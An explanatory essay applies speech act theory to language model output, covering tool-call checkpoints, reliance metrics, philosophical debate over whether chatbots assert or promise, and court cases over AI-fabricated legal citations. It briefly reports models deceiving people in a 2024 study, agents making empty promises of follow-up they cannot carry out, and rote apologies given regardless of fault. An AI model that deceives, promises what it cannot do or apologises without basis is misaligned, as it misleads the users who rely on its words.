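# How people and software treat language model output as fact, command or promise

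## How a generated sentence becomes a belief, an action or an obligation

A large language model is a computer program that extends a given text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and adding to the text. People put questions to such models in chat windows, companies use them to answer customers, and programmers connect them to databases, email and payment systems. In every case the output is a string of characters, and its effect depends on what people and software do with it. A reader may believe it, a program may act on it, or a customer may later insist that the company honor it. Some outputs are wrong, so someone or something should check them before they are used, but people disagree about who or what that should be.

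### Words, acts and uptake

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the words a speaker utters, with their meaning, from the act the speaker performs in uttering them and from the effects of uttering them. One of Austin's examples is "It is going to charge". A hearer can know what the words mean without knowing whether the speaker is giving a warning or making a remark. If it is a warning, the warning is the act, which philosophers now usually call a speech act. If the hearer gets scared and runs, that is an effect of the act.

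Austin added that a speaker has not warned an audience unless the audience hears the words and takes them in the right sense, which is called uptake. Uptake doesn't require agreement, since a hearer can understand a warning and ignore it. Some acts require more than uptake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a bet, which does not exist until the other side accepts it. For language model output, uptake is whether the receiver takes the string as a fact, an instruction, a promise or none of these. When the receiver is a program, which understands nothing, the term is used a little loosely to mean what the code does with the string.

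John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), sorted speech acts by their point, and three of Searle's five classes matter here.

Someone who asserts something presents it as true and is answerable for it. The listener may ask "How do you know?", and a speaker with no adequate reply has to take the claim back. A speaker who offers only a guess doesn't have to defend it in this way.

A command is meant to make the receiver do something. Between people, the speaker needs some authority over the listener, so a private who tells a general to clean up the room has at most made a suggestion. Programmers also use "command" for a string that makes a program do something. In that case, the program's permissions matter instead of the sender's rank.

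A commitment, such as a promise or an offer, obliges someone to do something in the future. It is harder to withdraw than an assertion, because a speaker can retract a mistaken claim alone but needs the recipient's agreement to be released from a promise.

Searle also borrowed an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that explains why the same words can go wrong in different ways. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes, and at the till the two lists are identical. The detective's words have to fit the world, so if he wrote "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list. The shopper has to make the world fit his words, so if he gets home with pork chops instead of bacon, rewriting the list doesn't fix the mistake.

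The words "assert", "order" and "promise" can describe what receivers do with a language model's text, whether or not the model itself does any of these things. Whether it does is disputed. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) argues that theories of such acts rest on assumptions about human speakers that fit language models badly.

### One sentence and three receivers

Suppose the model behind an online shop's chatbot writes "Order A17 qualifies for a refund of £120". This is false because the return period ended a week ago.

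The customer reads the generated sentence as an assertion, believes it, and so buys a replacement. Her loss depends on that belief, so a correction that reaches her before she buys prevents the harm.

The same string could also go to a payment program, where a developer's code looks for an order number and an amount and sends the money. The sentence is still grammatically a statement, but it works as a command in this system. Like the shopper's list, it is something to be matched. The shop's bank balance changes to fit the words, and editing the sentence afterwards does not bring the £120 back.

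The third receiver is a tribunal, which has to decide whether the sentence binds the shop after the shop refuses to pay and the customer complains. Both sides may agree by then that the sentence was false but still dispute whether the shop took on an obligation through it. Austin thought that a judge should be able to tell from a speaker's words which act the speaker had performed, though not what effects it had. That is difficult here because "qualifies" can report that a customer is eligible or make the customer eligible. Searle's comparison is the baseball umpire. "You are out" is a factual claim that can be mistaken, but once it stands, the runner is out for the purposes of the game. A clerk with the power to approve refunds can rule in much the same way, while a stranger in the queue who says the same words only offers an opinion.

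Whether a chatbot on a shop's own website is more like a clerk or a stranger is a legal question. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, which is not quite the same as holding a company to a promise.

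### The path from text to effect in software

Code that searches free-form text for an amount to pay breaks easily, and developers have mostly been advised against it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, recommends a tool call instead, which is structured output that names a program function and its arguments. The shop's application sends the model the customer's message and a list of available functions. If the model's output contains a tool call, the application runs the function and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an output without a tool call.

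A checkpoint is any step between generation and effect that can stop, change or delay an output. For order A17 the places for one are these:

| Stage | What happens | What a checkpoint can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The model outputs a call to a refund function, with "A17" and "120" as arguments | A filter scans the output before any other code uses it |
| Parsing | The shop's code extracts the function name and the arguments | Code rejects a malformed call, or an amount that is not a number |
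| Tool call | The shop's code matches the name to one of its own functions | Code compares the order's date and price with the refund rules, or a member of staff approves or refuses |
| Execution | The function instructs the payment provider to send £120 | The provider applies a spending limit or holds the payment for a day |
| Result | A confirmation goes back to the model, which generates a reply to the customer | A filter scans the reply, but the money has gone |

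Most checks can happen between the call and its execution because, in Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's code executes the call, and the shop can add any test it likes before that happens. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers. The developer usually sees those operations only after they have finished, so Anthropic would have to do any checking beforehand.

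A check at the parsing stage can confirm that a call has the right format, but not that the call is correct. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* includes issuing a refund for a lost order among its sample tools, and recommends a strict mode that makes calls reliably follow the declared format. The call for £120 on order A17 follows the format and is still wrong. OpenAI's advice not to have the model fill in what the application already knows is more useful here. If the customer picked A17 from a menu, the code can supply the order number itself and give the model a refund function that takes no arguments. The model can then no longer name the wrong order, though it can still ask for a refund that the rules forbid. OpenAI also tells developers to assume that one response may contain several calls, so a test that covers only the first call will miss the rest.

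When the chatbot only displays the sentence, the path is much shorter, and the customer forms the belief while reading. A filter can check the sentence before the chatbot displays it, but after that only the customer can.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three easily confused parts of that last check. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be wrong or need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision.

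Scepticism can start from the output, as when £120 strikes the customer as more than she paid. It can also start from the kind of content, since she may know that chatbots often get refund rules wrong and so doubt a figure that looks reasonable. Trying to verify an output is different from succeeding. The customer may open the shop's returns page, read the paragraph about a different class of goods, and come away reassured without having found the error.

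Doubting an answer does not guarantee that a person will check it, and checking it does not guarantee that they will rely on it appropriately. A customer in a hurry may doubt a chatbot's refund figure but buy the replacement anyway. Another, who dislikes chatbots, may reject the figure without checking it, and would have done the same had it been right. A shop that sees customers acting on false refund figures therefore does not yet know what to fix, because the customers may never have doubted the figures or may have had no convenient way to check them. Most experiments record only whether people relied on the answer in the end. Software is simpler in one respect, because it has no scepticism to measure and verifies exactly what a programmer wrote a test for.

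### Measuring reliance

Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. As probabilities:

overreliance = P(accept given wrong)

underreliance = P(reject given right)

Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the same two notions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, and note that the field has not settled on its metrics. Counting how often people accept what the system tells them does not work as a metric, and an example with small numbers shows why.

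Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. Anna accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Her overreliance and underreliance are both zero. Ben accepts all 10 wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. His overreliance is 100% and his underreliance is 10 out of 90, about 11%. Both have accepted 90 answers. In general, if a is the share of answers that are right, o is overreliance and u is underreliance, then

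acceptance rate = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × o

which is one equation with two unknowns. Somebody has to find out which answers were wrong before either unknown can be pinned down. Experimenters know this because they choose the questions. A shop in the ordinary course of business often does not.

Which answers a person accepts can greatly affect how many of their decisions are correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two times in three and a person who accepts its advice two times in three. If the person rejects only the wrong answers, all the final decisions are correct, but if they reject only right answers, just a third are.

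*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several other tests that researchers have used for excessive reliance. Under one, reliance is excessive if people accept answers more often than the system is right. Ben passes this test because he accepts 90% of answers and the system is right 90% of the time, even though he accepts every wrong answer. Under another, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Ben fails this test, but someone who accepts every answer passes it, because both rates are then 100%. Under the conditional definition, both people rely on the system excessively.

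It still leaves open which wrong answers to count. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has people decide first and then see the AI's suggestion, and looks only at cases where the two differ. It counts switching to a wrong suggestion as overreliance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, report figures of this kind from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, where the advisers were predictive systems rather than chatbots. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it in only 34% of cases. When they disagreed with incorrect advice, they rejected it in 80%, so overreliance by this definition was only 20%. But the AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases, and people had initially disagreed with it in only 13% of all cases. In the other 10%, they had already made the same mistake. If they kept those answers, they ended up with the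 wrong one in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, and the second better fits a customer who has no view about order A17 before the chatbot supplies one.

### What the misses cost

For actions, the quantity that matters in the end is the loss from bad ones that get through. If a system takes N actions, a share p of them are bad, checkpoints catch a share d of the bad ones, and each one missed costs c, then

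expected loss = N × p × (1 − d) × c

Suppose the shop's system issues 10,000 refunds a month, at £120 each. If 2% are wrong and the checkpoints catch 90% of those, 20 of the 200 wrong refunds get through, and the shop can expect to lose £2,400 a month. With ten times as many refunds, the expected loss is ten times as large, unless the checkpoints improve enough to catch 99% of the wrong ones, which would keep it at £2,400.

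If a member of staff is the only checkpoint, and every refusal stops the payment, then d in the formula is 1 minus that person's overreliance, as measured above. A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two miss different things. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of bad refunds will together catch 96% if their misses are independent, but still only 80% if they miss the same ones. The cost c is the average over the bad actions that slip through, so a check that stops small errors but misses large ones raises c.

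The formula does not include underreliance, so a checkpoint that refused every refund would bring the expected loss to zero. In the example, a checkpoint that wrongly stops 5% of the good refunds turns away 490 customers a month who were owed their money, and the shop has to count these refusals separately.

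## Whether a language model can assert, order or promise

A clerk who tells a customer that order A17 qualifies for a refund of £120 is responsible for that claim. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has made a claim when a model generates the same sentence. Most of their work on this question concerns assertion rather than orders or promises.

A sentence can be true or false even if nobody has asserted it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is true, but the speaker has not told anyone anything. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbot outputs have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot performs a speech act. If that is right, the sentence about A17 is false whether or not a language model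 can make assertions.

### The case that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne examine the thesis that chatbots can assert things and that some output from current chatbots counts as assertion. One argument for it concerns the function of chatbots. A model that has only learned to continue text may have no function beyond producing probable text. But developers then train it further to give correct answers, and people keep using it because the answers are informative often enough. So its sentences arguably acquire the function of informing people, which fits many standard accounts of assertion.

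Chatbots also seem to use text for different purposes. A false sentence counts as a hallucination in reply to a factual question, but not in a story that the user requested. That distinction makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts. And when a user challenges an answer, a chatbot will often explain, defend or withdraw it, much as people do with their assertions. Williams and Bayne do not think this behaviour settles whether chatbots can assert, but it makes the case for chatbots much stronger than the case for a clock.

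Some writers assume that a language model can assert. *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and treats this output as an assertion that claims knowledge the model lacks. The paper criticizes the model for breaking a rule for speakers, and this criticism holds only if the rule applies to models.

### What a chatbot may lack

Williams and Bayne also find the objections weighty. Anyone who thinks chatbots make assertions has to answer them, and those who disagree ought to explain why chatbots seem to.

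Some objections concern understanding and belief. A system that has learned only from text might not grasp what "red" means, and if it has no beliefs or intentions, its sentences may be as meaningless as words that ants happen to trace in the sand. Williams and Bayne reply that blind people partly understand "red", and that most leading systems now process images and sound as well as text. On belief, they cite an experiment on two LLaMA models. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting that activity, they made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that such models probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs, a modest claim that seems fair.

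Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can assert only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and those it interacts with must be able to impose sanctions on it. A pretrained model without further training fails the first requirement. A model that developers have tuned for correctness, or for keeping to its sources, may meet the first but still fail the second.

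The sanction is a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, this requires that the audience track the speaker's reliability, that the speaker be sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and some models may be sensitive to this because people's ratings of their answers shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that current chatbots have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. People track its accuracy and it responds to them, but it would be odd to say that it makes assertions or that the button punishes it.

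Williams and Bayne answer that the thermometer lacks more than interests. It cannot explain or defend a reading, or switch from reporting the temperature to telling a story. If it could, it would be less obvious that it was nothing like a speaker. This weakens the example, but the model still has nothing to lose. If customers stop trusting the shop's chatbot, it is the shop that loses sales.

The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller point out that an airport loudspeaker announcement informs passengers in the same way whether an employee or a computer produces it. A defender of chatbots could therefore concede that models lack beliefs and intentions, but insist that their output is "quasi-assertion" and informs people as assertion does.

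Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models do not assert. A person who successfully tells someone something takes the listener's goal into account and tries to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and holds that the listener is obliged to return it. Someone who walks off while another person is in mid-sentence owes that person an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing. So the chatbot cannot have had discursive respect for the user, which assertion requires. Almotahari also rejects the fallback of calling the output quasi-assertion. If quasi-assertion needs cooperation, models cannot do it either, and if it does not, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, perhaps closer to the alarm signals of monkeys.

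The step from "we owe it nothing" to "it has no respect for us" is open to question. Almotahari allows that an adult may have discursive respect for a very young child who owes none in return, because the adult is the child's caretaker. A critic could say that a chatbot might likewise take a user's goals into account even if the user owes it nothing. Almotahari also concedes that reliable outputs can give people knowledge even without discursive respect, so the passenger at the airport can still find the gate.

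### The argument from theory of mind

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, tries to rule out every kind of speech act at once. The argument begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that data about what goes with what cannot settle what causes what. Church records from Murcia in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836, show that a day was 71% more likely to bring rain when the church there had held prayers for it within the past month. The likely explanation is that droughts made people pray and that, in that region, droughts also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks something that a person brings about instead of merely observing:

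P(rain given prayer) > P(rain)

P(rain given do(prayer)) = P(rain)

A system that learns only the first kind of fact cannot work out the second. Tiehen holds that language models are in this position and so do not understand causes. On a leading theory in psychology, understanding minds means knowing how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, so models don't understand minds either. On an account that goes back to the philosophers Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson, asserting something means intending the listener to believe it by recognising that intention. A speaker with no concept of belief cannot have such an intention, and so cannot assert anything.

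One objection is that models do well on tests of understanding minds. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of nested mental states, compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that words like "belief" appear in text, so a model can learn how they pattern together without inferring the hidden mental states they refer to. Tiehen also argues that a system that understood people would use that understanding outside tests, by pleading, threatening or lying to get what it wanted. Tiehen found the evidence that models do this underwhelming, but accepts that regular deception would be strong evidence against this view, and mentions a 2024 study in which models appeared to deceive people deliberately.

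Tiehen acknowledges that each step has opponents. Some philosophers hold that to assert something is to express a belief, and a speaker may be able to do that without having the concept of belief. The causal premise is also less secure for agents than for the models Tiehen mainly discusses. When developers train a model on the results of its own tool calls, the data record what happened after the model acted, which is closer to the second line above than to the first.

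### Whether someone else speaks through the model

If the model cannot be responsible for the sentence about A17, perhaps the shop can. Philip Nickel proposed this idea in 2013, comparing machine speech to a request made by an eight-year-old girl whose father has sent her to buy flour. She does the talking, but her father is responsible for the request. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department implicitly endorses. The shop fits this pattern fairly well, since it put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, but that doesn't settle whether the law would hold the shop to the answer. A user can also be the speaker. Someone who has a model draft an email, reads the draft and sends it has asserted its contents.

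This proxy view is less convincing when nobody has adopted the output. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot a question, no employee of the developer sees the answer or agrees to stand behind it. Butlin and Viebahn add a difficulty that applies even to the shop. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion. A spokesperson who chooses the words does assert something, at least about what the employer thinks, and can lose credibility by getting it wrong. The shop's chatbot is hardly reading a script, since the shop never wrote or saw the sentence about A17. But if the chatbot is a spokesperson, all the objections about what it lacks apply again. The shop could still declare in advance that it stands behind whatever the chatbot generates. That would make the shop answerable for the output, though the declaration looks more like a guarantee than an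 assertion.

On widely accepted theories, chatbot outputs should be meaningless because nobody produces them with the intention of communicating, yet people learn things from them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that the outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a make-believe that users engage in. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, use the example of a friend pointing out part of the night sky to explain how people can learn from a fiction. The friend tells you to find Orion's belt. Neither of you believes that a hunter is up there, and you may not notice that you are pretending, but the pretence directs you to real stars. Similarly, a customer can find out about refunds by treating the chatbot as a speaker.

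Williams and Bayne object that the make-believe view makes a chatbot no different in kind from a calculator, only a better prop. Another worry is that some people do not take it as a game. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss the view as it applies to chatbots that imitate empathy, which critics fear people respond to as if they were real persons. The view is easier to defend in the refund case, because the customer who buys a replacement need not think that the chatbot is a person. She only has to believe, without pretending, that she will get her £120.

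### Changing the definition

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) predict that current theories of assertion will prove "parochial" because philosophers built them around human speakers. They recommend removing the features peculiar to humans until the notion of assertion can fit machines. Among candidate notions, they would choose the one that gives the audience the most knowledge. They do not carry out this project, and one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category even for people. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would have to write the revised theory and show that it is better than the existing ones. Until then, a looser definition can make it true that chatbots assert, but it does not help a customer decide whether to believe them.

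Williams and Bayne prefer to treat the ability to assert as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when her parents ask about her day only partly understands what she is doing, and losing credibility does her little harm. Still, it seems wrong to say she has told them nothing. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too, although their strengths differ from a toddler's. Green and Michel doubt that an utterance can be partly a speech act, since people normally think someone has either promised or not promised. Proto-assertion fits the mixed evidence about chatbots better than a yes or no does, but it leaves open who is responsible for the £120. When a toddler gets something wrong, people correct her, and if it matters they turn to her parents.

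### Orders

Unlike a request, an order needs no justification, but it needs authority, and a model has none of its own. If the shop's system displays "Ship A17 today" to a warehouse worker, the worker has to comply only because the shop has told its staff to follow the system. The proxy view is most plausible in cases like this and the traffic fines. If a general-purpose chatbot outputs "Restart your router", the user can treat it as advice and ignore it.

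Tiehen's argument also applies to orders and requests. Tiehen imagines a church that uses a chatbot to handle prayer requests. The chatbot might output "Please God, make it rain" on exactly the occasions when a human employee would, but on this account it would not be praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond.

Whether a language model can assert, order or promise makes no difference to software. A payment program runs a refund call if the format and permissions are right, whoever or whatever produced the call. The program cannot recognise anyone's intention, so on Tiehen's account even a programmer who types a command into it is not performing a speech act towards it.

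### Promises and the missing promiser

A promise has to bind someone, and it is of little use unless that party can do what was promised. It is easier to test whether the party can do it than whether the party is bound. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that promise to do something later, such as follow up on a request, when nothing in their tools or the surrounding software could carry it out. A developer can detect an empty promise of this kind from a single response by comparing the words with the agent's set-up, without waiting until the promised action is due.

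In one study, researchers gave models 293 follow-up requests in five set-ups that added, one at a time, the means to act after the conversation had moved on. Without such means, and told nothing about it, four small open models made empty commitments or failed in related ways in 45.9% of responses, and a frontier model did so in 4.4%. The frontier model kept its rate low by deferring and asking questions rather than by using the tools it had. Every model still made some promises without making the tool call needed to keep them. A call to a scheduling tool can make the follow-up happen, but it does not settle whether anyone owed it to the user.

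Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a chatbot promises or asserts. Promises and assertions create duties towards particular people. If a neighbour promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, you can complain in a way that a passer-by cannot. A chatbot's promise seems to give the user this kind of claim, but there may be nobody with a duty to meet it. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

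Löhr's main example is an imaginary home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which adapts to its owner over many months. If the owner orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon has to correct the mistake, and the proxy view works. But suppose Alexa "promises" to buy a new product as soon as it is available and then doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device is still learning. Löhr thinks Amazon did not make this promise and cannot explain why it was broken, while the device seems incapable of owing anyone anything. People must either widen their idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't really speak, in which case, Löhr says, we have no language for what they do. Löhr prefers to widen the idea of responsibility.

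That last step does not follow, because we can say that the device displayed a sentence in the form of a promise and that no purchase followed, without assigning the device a duty. The owner may have had a reasonable expectation but no entitlement. The excuse that the system is still learning is also weaker for a company that uses a chatbot to serve customers. The shop chose the model, knows its own refund rules, and could have checked the sentence about A17 before the customer saw it. Löhr's gap is most plausible for personal assistants that change after the sale and make small promises that no company reviewed.

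### Apologies as a test case

Apologies are harder to account for on these views than assertions are, because an apology admits a fault, takes responsibility and commits the speaker to doing better. Chatbots often produce them. In October 2024, Magnus and colleagues told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot generated an apology, sympathized with their frustration and offered to help make things right before it had any information about what the answer was.

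Magnus and colleagues place rote apologies, like the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold, at one extreme and categorical apologies, a term they take from the philosopher Nick Smith, at the other. In a categorical apology, the wrongdoer accepts the blame, regrets the wrong and undertakes not to repeat it. They argue that chatbots can give only rote apologies, however well the wording suits the occasion. Many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes the window, and even if later answers improve, the apology did not express a decision to improve them. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not they made a mistake.

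Make-believe might make a chatbot's assertion useful, but it does not do the same for an apology. When the customer pretends that the chatbot has told her about refunds, she arrives at a claim about the shop's rules that she can check, but when she pretends that it is sorry, she learns only what to imagine about the chatbot. Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change if a system apologised more strongly for worse mistakes and declined to apologise when its answer had been right, because the wording would then carry information about what had gone wrong.

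The proxy view makes somewhat more sense of chatbot apologies. A shop that reads the complaint, repays the customer and corrects its chatbot has done much of what a serious apology requires, and could use the chatbot to tell her so. Without those steps, the apology may do harm. Magnus and colleagues cite research in which users preferred chatbot apologies that included explanation and empathy, so a customer may trust the system more even though it is just as likely to be wrong next time.

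### Acting on words that nobody asserted

For someone who receives an output, the dispute mainly affects what kind of reason she has to believe it. If the shop asserted that A17 qualifies, the customer has the shop's word for it, so she can ask how the shop knows and complain if the claim is false. If nobody asserted it, the output is more like an instrument reading, and how far she should believe it depends on how often such readings are right. Chatbot answers can be good evidence on that basis, but she needs to know their record. If she asks the chatbot whether it is sure, she has to judge its reply in the same way.

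The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion distinguishes what asserting consists in from the surface features by which listeners recognise it, such as the indicative mood. A language model reproduces these features whether or not it is asserting anything, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is an assertion.

Model outputs also have effects whether or not they are speech acts. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, classify the outputs as speech acts, which Tiehen would reject, but they separate the act from its effects in the world. Someone who rejects their classification can still identify the effects: the customer has paid for her replacement, and a payment program that received a valid refund call has sent the £120.

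## The view that the person who uses an output must check it

If nobody takes responsibility for a model's sentence, whoever acts on it may have to check it. On this view, the customer should read the shop's returns policy before she buys a replacement for order A17, and a lawyer should look up every case a chatbot cites.

The argument for this view is that users know how they will use an output and can decide whether to act on it. A paragraph about refund law might go into a school essay or a court filing. The model's developer usually can't tell which, but the user knows and can decide how much checking the paragraph needs. By not acting on the output, the user can also prevent harm from an error, however it arose. Some errors are visible only to the user, such as when the model correctly answers a question that she worded badly.

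The argument is even stronger for professionals. Lawyers are trained to judge whether a citation is sound, and clients pay them for that judgement. Courts also rely on a lawyer's signature, which they could no longer do if lawyers could blame software for false citations.

### What providers' terms require

Model providers write this view into their contracts. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" for their use case before they use or share it, and they accept that they rely on it at their sole risk. As far as the law allows, OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Besides requiring users to check output, the terms forbid them to use output about a person for important decisions about that person, such as decisions on credit, housing or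 employment.

Google similarly asks users of its research assistant NotebookLM to "carefully evaluate all output" before relying on it, according to a notice quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

"The user" can mean the business that deploys a model or the person who reads its answer. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make a business customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy. If the shop's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, the shop has accepted that duty. The woman asking about A17 reads the answer but is not a party to that contract. The shop might try to pass the duty on to her with a notice, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* the tribunal held the company responsible. Whether or not such a notice shifts the liability, it may not lead anyone to check the answer.

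### Mata v. Avianca

Rule 11, which predates chatbots, makes lawyers in American federal courts answerable for the accuracy of what they file. Judge P. Kevin Castel applied it to the use of ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, just as lawyers properly use junior colleagues and databases, but that the rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" in ensuring that their filings are accurate.

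Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the response. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the response and filed it on March 1, 2023. The filing cited several decisions that did not exist. LoDuca had declared under penalty of perjury that its contents were true, but he had read none of the cited cases. He testified that he had read the filing "basically looking for a flow" and for grammatical errors.

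Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had put together, which also came from ChatGPT. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", began as a claim over a man's death and then became a claim by a passenger who had been denied boarding. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". LoDuca and Schwartz did not begin to admit what had happened until May 25.

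Schwartz had tried to check. He knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision, and he had looked for "Varghese" and failed to find it. He supposed that the case might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. His search had correctly found nothing, but he was not sceptical enough to conclude that the case did not exist. LoDuca was formally responsible for checking the work, but he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 20 years, and did not check anything important.

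Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely credited with an opinion. He based his finding of bad faith largely on what the lawyers did after the other side raised the problem, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had promptly admitted what they had done.

Castel attached the fake case, "Varghese", to his decision as an example, with a watermark warning people not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included its full text and added links from its citations. Within days, both companies had replaced the text with an image. A human reader would have understood the watermark, but the software that processed the decision evidently did not act on it.

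### The count since then

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions like Castel's. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The total was 2,334 by November 23, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

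Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 in 2026.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the 129 firms and offices in those cases were small, with 65 lawyers working alone and 51 firms of up to 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American profession and would make up much of any such list, so this share does not mean that their lawyers are more careless. They also have fewer people to check a draft, and some have limited access to research databases. Schwartz's firm, for example, could not easily search federal cases through its subscription.

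The problem extends beyond the United States and beyond case law. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony for an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

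These numbers are a poor measure of how often people fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. UNC Law Library is more concerned, because the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

The quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 940 of its cases date from before 2026, but it listed only 712 near the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.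 If that is right, lawyers are receiving fewer false citations, and the decline is not evidence that they have become better at catching them.

### Sanctions and new rules

Penalties vary widely. Among the American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment, counting both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees, was $3,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases. The largest payment was about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which the lawyers deleted fake citations but kept the statements of law those citations had supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports a ban for a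 submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

Judges tend to separate responsibility for a filing from the size of the penalty. In a Delaware case that Law360 describes in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules. One of them had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. In two appeals court decisions that Vaquill quotes, the judges wrote that they might have been, or probably would have been, more lenient if the lawyers had been open about their mistakes.

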